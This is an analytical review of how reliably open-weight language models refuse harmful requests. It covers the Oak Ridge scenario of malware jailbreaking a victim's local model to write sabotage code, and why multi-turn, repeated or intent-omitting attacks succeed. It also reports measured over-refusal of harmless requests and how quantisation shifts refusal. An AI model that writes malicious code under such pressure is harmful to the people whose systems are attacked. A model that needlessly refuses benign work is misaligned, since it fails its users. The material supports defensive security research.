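# Jailbreaking an unknown open-weight model: how refusal varies and which jailbreaks transfer

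## The attacker's problem: a model someone else chose

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A language model uses these numbers to turn the text it receives into the text it produces. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families. Most developers train their models to refuse requests for harmful help. People who want that help anyway look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to comply.

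A person attempting a jailbreak usually knows which model they are dealing with, but an intruder on someone else's computer may not. The intruder has to use whatever model the owner chose, which may be an altered version. How much not knowing the model protects the owner now matters in practice, because so many ordinary computers can run one.

### Models on ordinary computers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through an application or an API. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and roll out a fix to everyone at once. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and a fix reaches only the users who install it. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate than the common term "open source".

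The reasons for running an open-weight model locally are mostly mundane. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensitive data that has to stay on the premises and places without a reliable internet connection.

These models don't need a powerful computer, either. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, that Google designed for phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards. The 4-billion version fills 8 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 2.6 GB at 4 bits, though processing a long text adds nearly 5 GB in either case. Storing the parameters at lower precision is called quantisation, and it is a large part of why these models fit on home computers. Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, offers the 4-billion version as a 3.3 GB download that starts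 with one short command. Its page for the Gemma 3 family shows 32.1 million downloads.

Some owners never chose the model on their machine. Web browsers now come with small local models, and *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) notes that users may not be aware of them.

### Where refusal comes from

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal afterwards, in post-training. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's post-training included reinforcement learning, in which reward functions score the model's answers and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the reward functions came from models trained on human feedback, and the scoring was designed partly to minimise harmful output. The developers also removed unsafe answers from the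 training examples.

Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests. "Alignment" alone is broader, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked.

Refusal of this kind is a tendency stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of chemistry and programming. A model that declines to write a malicious program may still be able to write it. Because the training covered a finite set of examples, the model may refuse a request in one form and comply with it in another, and jailbreaks exploit this inconsistency. Companies that run closed models often add separate filters to catch what the model lets through. A model downloaded onto a laptop may have no such filter, which leaves its own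 tendency to refuse as the only safeguard.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as having drawn out the forbidden content. The judge may be a person, another language model or a program that searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, and the choice can greatly change the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models and scored the replies in different ways. For attacks that use languages scarce in training data, the mean success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the replies against scoring instructions. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is useless.

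Judges can also overrate some kinds of attack more than others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that jailbreaks that append strings of nonsense characters may produce more confused, invented answers, which common judges tend to score as successes. The paper adds that studies seldom define success. A success rate means very little unless it is reported with the judge and the criterion used.

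An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put skilled attackers' success rate at about 50% with 10 attempts. By this formula, that takes a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt, so the model's defences would look respectable in a single test. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times, unchanged, relying only on the randomness in the model's replies. The success rate was 50% by their stricter judge and 100% by keyword matching.

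Real attackers usually adapt, revising their attack in light of the target's replies, whereas a fixed attack stays the same regardless of the response. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that an adaptive attacker learns from every failure while a static defence doesn't change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks backed by considerable resources. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

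The source model is the one an attacker develops a jailbreak on, and the target model is the one they then try it on. A jailbreak transfers if it also succeeds on a target different from its source. An attacker who prepares a single fixed attack without knowing the target model relies entirely on transfer.

### Living off the land

Long before people kept language models on their laptops, intruders were using legitimate tools already on the systems they broke into, such as the scripting and administration programs that come with Windows. Security specialists call this "living off the land," and it lets intruders avoid bringing in malicious software of their own.

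CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in four other countries, explains why this works so well. Administrators use the same tools every day, so the intruder's activity looks like theirs. Security products often treat the tools as safe, and the intruder leaves few of the usual traces of malware. The intruder also doesn't have to develop any tools. When CISA's testers break into government networks to assess them, they frequently use these methods, and the defenders rarely notice.

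In 2022 the Russian group Sandworm used such techniques to trip the circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation, causing a power cut that coincided with mass missile strikes.

### The Oak Ridge scenario

In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, asked what happens when one of the tools an attacker finds already on a system is a language model. They circulated the paper in October 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in 2026.

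The intruder in the Oak Ridge scenario has already got into a user's account at some organisation and wants to do harm without importing known malware or touching the built-in tools that defenders watch most closely. The security company HYAS had already built an experimental keylogger, BlackMamba, that obtained its keylogging code from OpenAI's service while it ran. That design needs a connection to an outside company, which a defender can spot and block. A model on the victim's own machine avoids the need for that connection. In the Oak Ridge scenario, the software arrives without its harmful parts, uses the victim's model to generate them, and runs the result. A scanner that looks for known malicious code therefore has nothing to match in the file that arrived.

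The researchers built a working example in which a local Gemma 3 model supplied the code to sabotage another AI system's training by quietly deleting files from its training data.

The difficulty, as Oesch and colleagues recognise, is that the model may refuse, and the attacker has no say in which model it is. They sort machines into four tiers of exposure:

| What is on the machine | What the attacker needs |
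|---|---|
| No local model | Nothing helps; this attack is impossible |
| A strongly aligned model | A sophisticated jailbreak, which may still fail for some requests |
| A weakly aligned model | A simple jailbreak that misrepresents the context of the request |
| An uncensored model | No jailbreak; a direct request is enough |

An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses. People install these models for legitimate purposes, such as creative writing. Their place at the bottom of the table leads to the paper's most interesting suggestion, that an organisation should treat the safety alignment of its local models as part of its own security. Refusal, which we normally think of as protecting the public from the user, would in this case protect the user from an intruder.

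### How much the demonstration shows

The demonstration is convincing enough as proof that this can be done, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks, and the researchers themselves call it basic and preliminary.

It is not clear which model Oesch and colleagues used. They name a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 when they describe their first trials and a 6-billion-parameter one when they describe the finished software. Neither Google DeepMind's technical report nor Ollama's list of official sizes includes a 6-billion version. The figure is probably a mistake, but it could also refer to a modified model, since Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* reports more than 60,000 variants of earlier Gemma models. With that many variants, an attacker who learns only the family name may not know which model they are attacking.

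By the standards of the measurement studies above, the trials are anecdotal and provide no attack success rate. The model wrote a routine file-handling function when asked, refused an openly malicious request, and complied with that request once the researchers had added a jailbreak. They don't report how many attempts this took, how often it worked, or whether the resulting code would have done what they asked for.

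The finished software is weaker evidence of the jailbreak's effect than it first appears, because it is hard to know how much of the code the model would have written without the jailbreak. Most of the software required code that system administrators write routinely (finding files, deleting them, starting a service when the computer boots). The researchers say the model readily wrote the start-up service.

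A more basic problem is that the test left out the uncertainty an attacker faces with an unknown model, because the researchers prepared their jailbreak in advance for the same model they used it on. Oesch and colleagues do say that a jailbreak's effectiveness varies a good deal between model families, sizes and versions, and that one that works on the small Gemma may fail on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. That is a reasonable guess, but they report no trial on a Llama or any other second model. They also list four ways an attacker might cope with the uncertainty, and they expect any advantage it gives the defender to shrink as people catalogue more jailbreaks, but they provide no measurements to support these claims either.

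The tiers are also a sensible way to think, but the paper doesn't define the boundary between "strongly aligned" and "weakly aligned". Read literally, the weak tier includes the researchers' own Gemma, since a simple jailbreak worked on it. A model could also fall into different tiers for different requests. The paper partly acknowledges this when it says that with strongly aligned models the attacker may fail "entirely for certain payloads".

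### The attacker who brings their own model

All of this applies to an attacker facing a model someone else chose. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model onto their own hardware is in a far stronger position, because they choose the model, know exactly what it is, and can work on it unobserved for months. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such an attacker can trivially switch off any filters that came with the model, and that enough further training will remove any model's safeguards. They count thousands of text models already retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Serious criminals seem likely to take this route. In the threat assessment *LLMs & Ransomware*, SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, expects the most capable groups to host open models themselves to escape the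 restrictions of commercial services.

Refusal can at best delay that attacker, who already knows the model. The intruder who lives off the land has given up those advantages for stealth. Bringing an uncensored model onto the victim's machine would defeat the purpose of using only what is already there, so they have to work with the owner's model and whatever refusals it has. Their software can still read the model's replies, so in principle it could adapt its attack, although the Oak Ridge software carried a fixed one.

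How much not knowing the model hinders an attacker depends on facts that the Oak Ridge paper leaves open. If models refuse very different things and each needs its own jailbreak, an intruder with one prepared attack will often fail. But if most models on most machines can be jailbroken with much the same inputs, it hardly matters which one the owner installed.

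## Benchmark comparisons: how refusal differs from model to model

Open-weight models differ widely in what they refuse. Given the same harmful requests, one model with about 7 billion parameters gives harmful answers to almost none of them, while another of the same size does so for nearly a third. These differences are only partly consistent. The order of the models changes with the prompts, the judge and how hard the attacker pushes, and a model near the top of one comparison can rank near the bottom of the next. If the differences were fully consistent, not knowing which model was on a stranger's computer would be a serious problem for an intruder.

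### Refusing too much and too little

A model can mistakenly refuse a harmless request. When someone asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program, it declined to help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, counted this kind of mistake separately from the more obvious one. They gave four sets of English prompts to 21 open-weight models (their appendix lists 22) and collected more than 7.1 million responses. Two judges, a Llama model and a Qwen model, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The labels yield two conditional probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given":

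over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

These two rates don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or doing harm, for instance by correcting a false premise. Such responses count as safe, so a harmful compliance rate of 1% doesn't mean that the model refused the other 99% of requests.

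Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation across their models between needless refusals and harmful answers (−0.032, on a scale from −1 to 1), though one might expect a cautious model to have more of the former and fewer of the latter. Four models show how the two can be unrelated. The figures come from OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
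|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests, yet gave harmful answers to more than one in ten harmful requests. Qwen did well on both measures. Models probably differ both in how cautious they are and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that contain an alarming word. A model that distinguishes them poorly can refuse many harmless requests and still answer harmful ones. So you can't tell much about how a model will treat malicious requests from how often it refuses harmless ones.

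Some of these figures are less precise than they look. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts but only 655 harmful ones. Llama and Qwen each answered only one or two of the harmful prompts, so the gap between their rates is not meaningful. DeepSeek answered nearly 200, so its difference from the other two is real. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 21 models. By the usual formula, its true value could lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41.

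### Do families behave alike?

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that refusal varies less within a model family than between families. Their main evidence comes from ToxiGen, a set of roughly 250,000 prompts about social groups, half of them toxic. Three generations of small Llama models had harmful compliance rates of at most 0.11%, but they refused between 7% and 17% of the harmless prompts. Three generations of small Qwen models refused only about 3% of the harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training shapes refusal more than a model's size or architecture does, and that one model is reasonably representative of its family.

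The statistical evidence for this is weak. The test of the difference between families gives p = 0.07 for over-refusal and p = 0.14 for harmful compliance. If the families didn't differ, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 7% and 14% of the time, and the conventional threshold is 5%. These p-values are what a comparison of just six models, three from each family, would give. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the small number of generations limits the test.

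Their own appendix also shows large differences within a model family. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.67%, and Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26%. Harmful compliance rose from 0.30% for Llama-3-8B to 4.36% for Llama-3.3-70B. Using Llama-3-8B's rates to predict Llama-3.3-70B's would overestimate over-refusal by a factor of about 40 and underestimate harmful compliance by a factor of about 15. Knowing a model's family therefore helps somewhat in predicting its refusals, but much less than knowing the exact model.

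### Plain requests and sustained pressure

The audit mostly measured how models respond to a single direct request. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) instead tried to persuade eight open-weight models through conversation. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they used one of those products to run the attacks.

Each model received 1,024 separate prompts, which the researchers picked at random from Cisco's private database of harmful requests and jailbreaks. An automated attacker then held conversations with the models, mostly of five to ten turns, and revised its requests in the light of each reply. The separate prompts were thus fixed attacks and the conversations adaptive ones. These are the attack success rates:

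| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Al Hasan and Biswas's audit found that Llama and Qwen models rarely complied with harmful requests, but larger models from both families complied in more than 85% of Cisco's conversations. Size doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It gave harmful answers to 4.36% of the plain harmful requests in OR-Bench, while 16.7% of Cisco's single prompts and 87.0% of its conversations succeeded against it.

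The studies used different requests and different judges, so these three numbers aren't directly comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because a blunt request for something harmful looks a lot like the examples in safety training, while the same goal spread over several innocent-looking turns doesn't. Refusing a plain request and withstanding pressure are different properties, and a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro also blocked direct harmful requests but gave way to jailbreaks.

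Part of the gap Cisco found between single prompts and conversations may exist because a conversation gives the attacker more tries. Across the eight models, the average success rate was 13.1% for single prompts and 64.2% for conversations. If every turn were an independent attempt with a 13.1% chance of success, about 50% of five-turn conversations and 75% of ten-turn conversations would succeed. This calculation is crude, since turns build on each other and the early ones may contain no harmful request. But it suggests that persistence could account for much of the increase, without any special weakness in long dialogues.

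Chang and colleagues think the models differ because Google and OpenAI put more work into safety, whereas Meta, Alibaba and Mistral shipped capable models and left protection to whoever deploys them. They infer this from the companies' technical reports, and their data can't confirm it. Gemma's good result in conversation is especially hard to interpret, because this Gemma has only 1 billion parameters and was by far the smallest model in the test. It may have been too weak to follow the attacker's conversation through to a harmful answer. On single prompts, which demand less of a model, it did worse than Qwen.

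There are other reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both ran the conversations and scored them. Cisco counts revealing confidential instructions as a failure, as well as producing harmful content. It reports 499 conversations "across all models" but doesn't make clear how many each model had, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test with the same prompts. Cisco also sells the kind of protection the report recommends, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results. The direction of the result is still not in doubt, given how well adaptive attacks did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

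The size of this gap matters a good deal for the intruder on someone else's computer. The fixed attack in the Oak Ridge software is closer to Cisco's single prompts, which failed nearly four times in five even against the least resistant model. An adaptive version would be closer to Cisco's conversations.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a more extreme difference between models under jailbreaking. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers added a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The US models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so publishing the weights doesn't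 by itself make a model this easy to jailbreak. The announcement openly favors American AI over Chinese AI, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to attribute to presentation.

### Instructions to a robot

Changing the setting can change the models' ranking as much as adding pressure does. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot that looks after hospital patients. Each prompt contained a description of the room and a list of 11 actions the robot could take, followed by one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or reply with a plan of action. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

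Without any jailbreak, the average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. Violation rates were lower for overtly destructive instructions than for plausible-sounding ones, such as changing the settings on a medical device.

Llama did worst of all the families. Its 17 models averaged 80.7%, and all exceeded 60%, although the audit had classed Llama as a conservative family that refuses too much. Gemma 3 1B, the model that resisted Cisco's conversations best, violated the principles more than 80% of the time. Safety alignment that works on toxic statements about social groups seems to carry over badly to robot commands. The models also have to produce a plan in a fixed format from a short list of actions, which leaves less room for the cautious half-answers possible in a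 chat.

Like the audit, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no relationship between over-refusal and violation rates (a rank correlation of −0.099 across the 72 models), which makes the audit's result more believable. Their results on model families differ from the audit's. Larger models and newer models were safer in the robot test, and once Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date, family explained practically none of the remaining variation among open-weight models. They had only four families and call this result suggestive, but it still weakens the idea that a family has a fixed character. Some apparent family traits may come from comparing one developer's old, small models with another's new, large ones.

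### Current open models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 models more recent than most of those above. Its main test covers 15 categories of harm, with 100 human-written conversations in each. Sixty of the 100 have a single turn, and the other forty have about three on average. Roughly half of all the conversations are adversarial. A response to a harmful request passes if the model refuses or "pivots", meaning it helps with a different goal, such as prevention.

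Reflection AI also tested the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. An automated user began with a legitimate task and pushed towards a harmful one over up to 15 turns. The table shows the results for seven of the models. Higher scores are safer in the two refusal columns, and lower scores are safer in the agent column.

| Model | Refused or pivoted, cyberattack requests | Refused or pivoted, biological weapons requests | Harmful compliance as an agent |
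|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 83.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% | 78.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 79.6% | 61.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.4% | 59.9% | 4.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.2% | 65.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.9% | 24.4% | 52.7% |

The most striking difference is between DeepSeek's two Flash models. A minor update more than doubled the refusal of cyberattack requests and cut harmful compliance as an agent from 52.7% to 4.4%. An intruder who knew only that a machine had some version of DeepSeek V4 on it could therefore predict very little about what the model would refuse. Newer versions also don't refuse more in every category. Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, refusal of biological weapons requests rose from 57.0% to 65.7%, while refusal of cyberattack requests fell from 71.7% to 65.2%.

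The models also rank differently in the agent column. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the firmer models in conversation but one of the weakest as an agent, and Kimi K3 was the reverse. Reflection AI left weapons and cyberattacks out of the agent tests because it found them hard to simulate realistically, so the tests don't show how these models would handle an intruder's request for malicious code.

The 13 models would be hard to tell apart in everyday use. Reflection AI gave them 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the models refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of the prompts. An owner could use any of them for months without learning how it responds to a dangerous request.

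Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, against competitors' models, so its results deserve some scepticism, particularly because Beam had the highest overall rate of refusals and pivots on harmful requests. The company had also trained Beam with a reward that treated refusals and pivots in much the same way as the test did, which probably gave it an advantage. Still, the company reported that Beam was also strict with harmless requests in the same sensitive areas, complying with only 81.5% of them. It published other unflattering results too, including that several models did better than Beam as agents.

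Beam's training record helps explain why over-refusal and harmful compliance are not correlated across models. At one stage, a preliminary version of Beam became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. Nakao and Takemoto saw the same trade-off between caution and helpfulness among successive versions of Claude and of Gemini. The trade-off disappears in comparisons of models from many developers, presumably because some developers are better at teaching a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

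Even a high refusal rate didn't stop a persistent attacker. Reflection AI hired the security company Gray Swan to run automated attacks on Beam, with up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. In the cyber domain, individual attempts seldom worked, but repeated attempts could succeed in most scenarios.

These results also have limited relevance to models that run on an ordinary laptop. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the small Gemma in the Oak Ridge demonstration. Home computers run smaller models, which the robot study suggests are generally less safe.

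### Requests for malicious code

Much of the research on refusal doesn't test whether a model will refuse to write malware, which is what matters to an intruder using a local model for that purpose. About three-quarters of the prompts in the audit came from ToxiGen and deal with social groups. None of OR-Bench's ten categories, which range from privacy to self-harm, covers malicious code. Cisco sent each model 65 prompts on malicious code, and Chang and colleagues list it among the kinds of harm with consistently high success rates. With only 65 prompts, though, a success rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

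The most informative test comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), though it used only 30 requests. CAISI ran this Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and asked it for help with cyberattacks, including writing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests under the most effective one. That jailbreak also tended to make the answers less detailed.

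CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, using up to 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 never refused, although the work was at least as dangerous as most of what it had declined in the other test. It ran without extra filters in both tests, and the difference was that the ExploitBench tasks didn't state a malicious purpose.

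Other evaluations had similar results. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations. But in Reflection AI's conversations, the same model refused or redirected two-thirds of the harmful cyber requests. UK AISI writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

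This makes sense because security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. CAISI gave its 30 requests an explicit malicious purpose because much of cybersecurity serves both attack and defence. A model that relies on the stated purpose will help attackers who leave out their malicious intent.

In the Oak Ridge scenario, most of the code the intruder needed was routine, so the intruder seldom had to make an openly malicious request, and differences in how models respond to such requests may matter little. The evidence is incomplete because these evaluations concern large models doing difficult work, and a small model on a laptop might fail at the same tasks without refusing them. But it suggests that refusal rates from chat benchmarks overstate the protection an owner gets from a local model.

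### How measurement reorders the models

Studies disagree partly because the models differ and partly because of how researchers count, including which judge they use. In the audit, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, and the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. A refusal is easy to recognise, but people and models disagree about how much help makes a hedged answer harmful.

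Al Hasan and Biswas used the Llama judge for their main results, so a Llama model was grading other Llama models and, in one case, itself. To check the judges, one author read 50 responses from XSTest, a smaller set of prompts, on which the two judges had disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. It is hard to see how both figures can be right, because they total 88 and a reader can't normally agree with both sides of a disagreement. The appendix also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read. The check therefore offers little reassurance about the harmful compliance figures, though the over-refusal figures don't depend on it.

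Partial compliance is even harder to score. Suppose someone asks for help with a cyberattack and the model replies in general terms, leaving out everything that would make the attack work. Reflection AI counts this as a failure by the model because it attempted the request. Al Hasan and Biswas could count it as safe compliance, and so as a success for the model. Keyword matching would score it as a successful jailbreak. Models that often hedge will therefore rank higher or lower depending on which rule the researchers chose.

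In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) graded responses on a five-step scale that runs from full compliance through partial compliance and indirect refusal to direct refusal, with a separate label for responses that contain nothing useful. They asked 19 models, some open-weight and some closed, for help with designing proteins. Each of the 47 tasks came in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. In the most dangerous version, half of the 18 leading models often helped while adding warnings or leaving things out, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

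The models' refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi hardly distinguished between dangerous and harmless requests, refusing 95.3% of those about the most dangerous targets and 91.5% of those about harmless human proteins, so its high refusal rate doesn't show that it is the safest model. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for dangerous targets minus the rate for harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 scores about 0.04 out of a possible 1.

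In Reflection AI's test, the same Kimi K2.6 refused or redirected only 52.4% of harmful requests about biological weapons, which put it near the bottom of that column, although it looked like the strictest model available in the protein-design test. The requests in the two tests differ a good deal, since protein design is specialised work and Reflection AI's conversations cover biological harm more broadly. How the testers accessed the model may also matter. Weidener and colleagues reached every model through online services, where a provider can add its own filters, and they partly attribute the very high refusal rates of Anthropic's closed models to such filters. A provider's filters wouldn't apply to a downloaded model. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself.

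Llama 3.3 70B shows the opposite discrepancy. It seemed fairly safe on OR-Bench, where it gave harmful answers to 4.36% of the harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues then gave it 15 further biology prompts that openly sought to increase harm, with no defensive or medical purpose, and that they thought any well-aligned model should refuse. They sent each prompt five times, and the model refused once in 75 attempts. In this test they looked only for refusals and didn't check whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

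## Installation tests: how one model comes to refuse differently

A model with the same name can refuse different requests on different computers. Benchmarks mostly test the developer's own release, but the copy on a laptop is usually set up differently. Someone has compressed it to save memory, an application adds its own instructions, and the owner may have changed the settings or downloaded a version that a hobbyist trained further. Some of these changes barely affect refusal, while others remove most of it, so an intruder who correctly guesses that the model is Llama 3.2 3B still doesn't know exactly what it will refuse.

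### Quantisation

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each parameter. Four bits allow only 2⁴ = 16 different values, so a typical conversion program splits the parameters into small groups and rounds each one to the nearest of the 16 values available to its group. If W stands for the original parameters and Q(W) for the rounded ones, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

and the quantised model is simply the original with E added. Each error is tiny, but there are billions of them, and refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. When a model is almost equally likely to open with an apology or with an answer, a very small change can decide which it does.

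Studies disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with the most precise version of each model. Eleven were 4-bit versions made with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and in seven of these the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. On a separate count by a judge model, the largest change was 57 points. The writing quality of those seven versions barely changed or even improved, so an owner who checked only that would have missed the problem.

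*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports much more reassuring results from about 322,000 responses by nine models. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%.

The studies may disagree because Kadadekar counted lost refusals, while Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks. If a damaged model gives an incoherent answer to a harmful request, it has lost a refusal, but the attack hasn't succeeded. The studies also tested different models, and Kadadekar's two largest losses came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. Both studies used AWQ, so the quantization method doesn't explain the disagreement.

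Quantisation may well weaken safety more in small models. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that it raised attack success by 3.0 and 4.4 points on two benchmarks in a 7-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered it in a 13-billion-parameter one. One model of each size is weak evidence, but a review of earlier work in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also describes larger models as more consistent across quantisation methods. According to the same review, training a model to work at low precision tends to weaken its safety, while the evidence on quantising a model after training is inconclusive.

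*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the most careful attempt to explain the disagreement. Kaya first measured how much refusal appears to change when the model itself has barely changed. Storing three small models at 8 bits hardly affected how well they predicted text, but it altered the wording of most replies and changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. The verdicts changed in both directions, and the changes roughly cancelled out. Counting individual changed answers therefore makes quantisation look more harmful than it is.

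Kaya found that 4-bit quantization made one model harder to jailbreak and another easier, each in a different test. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at full precision. It also seemed to refuse more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5 3B didn't change significantly on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

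To find out why, Kaya built altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B with parameters W + *a*E, where W is the original parameters and E is the rounding error. Setting *a* to 1 reproduces the ordinary 4-bit model, 2 doubles the error, and −1 reverses it. The change in compliance grew almost in proportion to *a*, and was estimated to go in the opposite direction when the error was reversed. Kaya also shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size, and on average these versions behaved much like the originals. So the effect comes from the particular pattern of rounding errors, and a different conversion program produces a different pattern. However, Kaya tested only six random versions of each model, and compliance in individual Llama versions changed by as much as 7 points.

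Kaya's explanation fits what happened when both researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows changes in percentage points from the uncompressed model.

| 4-bit version | Compliance with jailbreaks (Kaya) | Refusal of harmful requests (Kadadekar) |
|---|---|---|
| Default of the MLX software | −10.3 | – |
| GPTQ | −5.2 | −20.9 |
| AWQ | +1.0 | −22.7 |
| Q4_K_M | +2.5 | less than 3 either way |

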